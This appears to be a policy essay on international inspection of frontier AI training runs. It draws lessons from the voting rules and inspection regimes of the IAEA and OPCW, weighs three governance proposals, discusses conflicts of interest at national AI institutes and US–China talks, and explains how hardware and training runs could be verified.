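The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and does not require them to accept inspection. All five have voluntarily agreed to some inspection. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that these voluntary offers were meant to calm other countries' fears that inspection would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

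The American agreement excludes facilities with "direct national security significance", and the US government decides which facilities to list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *IAEA Safeguards* said in December 2020 that the list had close to 300 facilities. The IAEA had selected about 20 of them since 1980 and was then inspecting only one. The conference paper *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* counts more than 700 inspections, but the government can remove a site from the list or shield sensitive information during a visit. Britain can also withdraw sites and material for national security reasons.

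This light treatment makes some sense for nuclear weapons, since there is little point in checking whether a country that openly has a nuclear arsenal is secretly trying to build one. That reasoning does not apply to AI, where inspectors would be trying to prevent accidents and loss of control as well as the spread of a weapon. The most dangerous training runs will probably take place in the leading countries, so a similar exemption would leave most of the hazard uninspected.

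### Who votes on a chemical inspection

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. A conference of all member states elects 41 of them to an Executive Council for two-year terms. The convention shares the seats among regions and sets some aside for countries with large chemical industries. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

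The convention has a better rule for challenge inspections, which any member can demand at a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

An AI treaty could copy this rule almost word for word, but the rule has no effect unless a state requests a challenge inspection, and none did in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a retaliatory request, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. For AI, it would be safer to make inspection automatic for training runs above a certain size, so that no government had to accuse another.

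### The vote to name attackers

During the Syrian civil war, OPCW inspectors could establish that chemical weapons had been used but could not say who had used them. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations named those responsible until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in November 2017, as VOA reported.

Britain and 11 other countries then tried to get round the veto by asking for a special session of the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). In June 2018 the conference gave the secretariat the power to identify attackers. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

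The proposal passed because abstentions did not count. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it received 82 out of 106, or about 77 per cent. If abstentions had counted, as they do in the Executive Council, it would have had only 62 per cent and would have failed. Designers of an AI body should pay close attention to whether abstentions count, because many governments will not want to vote against either the United States or China.

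In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018), Russia's delegate expressed "categorical disagreement" with the decision and objected to what he called the politicisation of the organisation. Russia also argued that the Security Council should handle such questions and that the conference could not add to the convention's powers by a simple vote. The argument about the vote has some force, since governments may hesitate to join a body whose powers can grow without their consent. But Russia had just used its Security Council veto to end the previous investigation.

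Britain was not neutral either, since it had blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Russia denied responsibility. Russia and China tried to delay the new investigation team that November, but Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) reports that they failed.

In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. HSToday reports that the Executive Council then adopted a decision against Syria with 29 votes, one more than it needed. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote.

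Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023, when the conference gave the three open Eastern European seats to Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. An election can keep a suspected state off the Council, but it is cruder than recusal because it excludes the state from every case, including those in which it has no special interest. The 2023 election also put Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, on the body that would consider accusations against Russia. A rule requiring states to recuse themselves from cases that concerned them would have kept both countries out of those decisions.

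### Three designs for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. The agency would cover projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers used a model.

Their short post did not specify who would vote. A close copy of the IAEA would give the United States and China permanent seats in practice, with no duty to step aside when the board discussed their own projects. An AI agency would also need a different approach to military work. Nuclear inspection treats peaceful and military activities separately, and even a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could avoid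 review by moving a training run to a military laboratory.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different system later that year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models, by checking whether each government regulated its developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also deny those countries advanced chips. The proposal is based partly on the bodies that set international rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering.

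Certification would protect secrets well, because international inspectors could examine a regulator without seeing a model's weights. A country could refuse inspection, but would then lose its certificate and some of its trade. However, a regulator with an excellent reputation can still approve something dangerous, as America's aviation regulator did when it certified the 737 MAX. Members would also have to decide who votes on certificates, and states that expect to be reviewed themselves may be lenient with one another. The proposal leaves out military AI.

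The third design would ban the largest training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. The limit of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Members would also have to track their AI chips and stop some kinds of research.

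A fixed ban gives members with a stake in the outcome less to decide, because nobody votes on whether a particular run above the limit is safe. Their conflict of interest would instead affect decisions about changing the limit or ending the ban. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and in practice the other members could not outvote either on something it cared about. The limit would also have to cover military runs, because military control does not make a run safer.

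| Body or proposal | Who decides | Can a state block review of its own project? | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A board of 35 states, usually by simple majority | The five nuclear-weapon states choose which sites to offer; others have no such right but may refuse entry in practice | Outside inspection in the nuclear-weapon states |
| OPCW | A council of 41 states, usually by two-thirds | It has no vote on a challenge inspection, but may refuse entry in practice | Covered |
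| An IAEA for AI | Not settled | Depends on the voting rules | Not settled |
| Certification of countries | Members of a new organisation, under rules not yet agreed | It can refuse, but loses its certificate and some trade | Excluded |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | The largest runs are banned, so there is no review to block | Would need to be covered |

The three AI designs are partly compatible. An international body could certify national regulators for ordinary models and inspect the largest training runs directly. The MIRI limit could be reserved for emergencies, but a treaty would have to define the trigger in advance. Otherwise, the states with the most to lose from a halt would be arguing about it during a crisis.

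### Governments that review companies they promote

For now, governments test frontier models through national institutes. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The Commerce Department also promotes exports of American AI, and CAISI's findings can help or hurt that work.

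In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found DeepSeek's models less capable and much easier to misuse, and the commerce secretary presented the results as evidence of American dominance. The findings may well be right, and other researchers can check them because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. They could not check a favourable report on an unreleased American model in this way.

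Britain's AI Security Institute is in a similar position. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tries to attract AI investment. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI about using the company's models in public services and possibly investing in British data centres. The agreement also covered sharing more technical information with the institute. If the institute later reported a serious danger in one of OpenAI's models, the finding would reflect badly on a deal its own department had made.

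The institutes' staff may still be strict, since developers do not pay their salaries and governments have good reasons to want some dangers found. A government that plans to use a model will want to know if an enemy can hijack it, but it may be less eager to hear reasons to delay a model that gives it a lead over a rival. The institutes' reports are therefore probably more reliable on security flaws than on whether development should slow down.

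The same conflict affects American plans to vet models before release. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design a review. The government would get early access to new models, but a bad result would not necessarily stop a release. One option would put the National Security Agency (NSA) and other security offices in charge.

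Hatheway objects that companies would help to design the review of their own products, and that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The second objection is weaker, because even without the power to block a release, early access could give the government time to fix software that a new model was about to make vulnerable. But the NSA spies on foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to keep a model's hacking ability for its own use. An evaluator with no operational use for the model would be easier to trust.

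Hatheway would prefer a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with public and charitable funding. Without a legal right of access, they would depend on developers, as METR does. The United States could also separate promotion from evaluation within government. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress divided its work and gave regulation to a new body, the NRC. With a similar split for AI, evaluators would no longer answer to the department that promotes AI sales abroad, though it would not stop a president from wanting powerful AI.

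### The international network and the US–China talks

National institutes already cooperate through an international network, whose ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, first met in November 2024. They have tested models together, partly to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. In late 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

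Common methods would help any future inspectors. But the network has no inspectors of its own, and its members do not have to let one another test their companies' models. China was not a founding member, so even a much stronger network would have left out one of the two leading AI powers.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

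After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that used AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. The promise is sensible, but neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping it. An outside observer might see a strike but not know whether a person had approved it or had simply clicked on whatever the system recommended.

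As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has announced that the other may inspect its training runs. Their leaders are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The warning channel could still be useful, as it would have been after the Hugging Face attack if the victim had been in China. But it works only if the country with the problem notices it and admits it.

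### What an outsider could check

An agreement between rivals needs facts that each side can check for itself. For AI, the easiest facts to check are physical. The largest training runs need big data centres, which use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could also compare production records with the number of chips they find.

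Both methods work much better for large runs than for small ones. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, as much power as a small town uses. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, would take about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. Those chips would fit in an ordinary office building, so satellites would probably miss them. A treaty with a low limit would have to rely on tracking chips.

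A trusted computer could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from less than about 150 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks cause delays. The method also fails if somebody can copy the secret code out of the chip.

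It is harder to show what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model, proposes that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen steps to check that they led from one fingerprinted version to the next. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, repeating 300 randomly chosen steps would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false step.

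That calculation depends on the repeated steps giving the same result, but tiny rounding differences between chips can change the result. Inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trusted and that kept the inspectors from taking the developer's secrets. Even a perfect record of a declared run would not reveal an undeclared run on other chips, so inspectors need a count of the chips as well as the training record.

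Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed such methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in 2025. They identified six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several of them at once. But they warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. States could already count buildings and many of the chips, but could not yet reliably verify a rival's account of its training.

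Even perfect monitoring of the hardware would leave some questions open. Inspectors could confirm the size of a training run without learning whether the resulting model was dangerous. Better training methods could produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so any fixed limit on operations would become less protective over time. It would also be hard to prove that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. A training run might leave no evidence on a wiped computer, whereas inspectors in Iran could find traces of uranium years after the work that left them.

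Reinforcement learning is also difficult to monitor because the model spends much of a run generating attempts at a task, which looks much like answering customers' questions. Inspectors who measured only how heavily the chips were used could mistake part of a hazardous run for normal business. They would need to see how the results were used to update the weights, which would bring them closer to the developer's most valuable secrets.

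### Would the leading states submit?

An obvious objection to international inspection is that the countries with the most advanced AI will refuse it. On 19 November, Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that could control or restrain the technology, and would not allow it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* gives the fullest account of his remarks. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but that does not mean China would admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories.

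The objection has some historical support. The five nuclear-weapon states kept their military sites out of IAEA inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect military and commercial secrets. AI developers have similar secrets, and many data centres serve both ordinary customers and the armed forces.

Leading states have accepted intrusive inspection when their rival accepted it too. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside an American one. Each country could see for itself what the other was doing, and no international board could outvote either of them. This suggests that an AI treaty between the United States and China might be a more realistic start than a world agency. Other countries would then be relying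 on two reviewers with their own interests at stake, so they would have reason to ask for the inspection results.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that powerful states will sometimes accept international inspection. The United States and Russia both destroyed their declared stocks under OPCW inspection, with the United States finishing in July 2023. But their armed forces had largely stopped valuing these weapons, whereas the United States and China both expect to become stronger through AI. The precedent would become more relevant if American and Chinese leaders came to see certain training runs as a danger to themselves.

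Verification would also affect the two governments' willingness to agree. Suppose a country would gain three times as much from an undetected secret run as it would lose if caught. It would expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection was at least 75 per cent. With today's methods, neither government could be confident that the chance of detecting a run of moderate size was that high, so each has a reason to refuse a strict limit even if it would prefer that both obeyed one. Better monitoring devices could make both willing to accept a strict limit, even if their goals stayed the same.

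In the meantime, other countries have some influence because they could require certification for AI products sold in their markets, as Trager and colleagues suggest. The European Union's market is large enough for such a rule to matter. The rule would have less effect on a model that a company or an army used only internally. A boycott of American AI would be expensive for countries whose businesses depended on it, and the United States could retaliate.

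The two governments could use their warning channel to judge how reliably each reports incidents before they agreed to any inspection. Some incidents become public through victims, journalists or former employees. If one government had already reported those incidents through the channel, the other would have a reason to take its later reports more seriously. Otherwise, the other would have little reason to trust a promise to report dangerous training runs without inspectors to check it.
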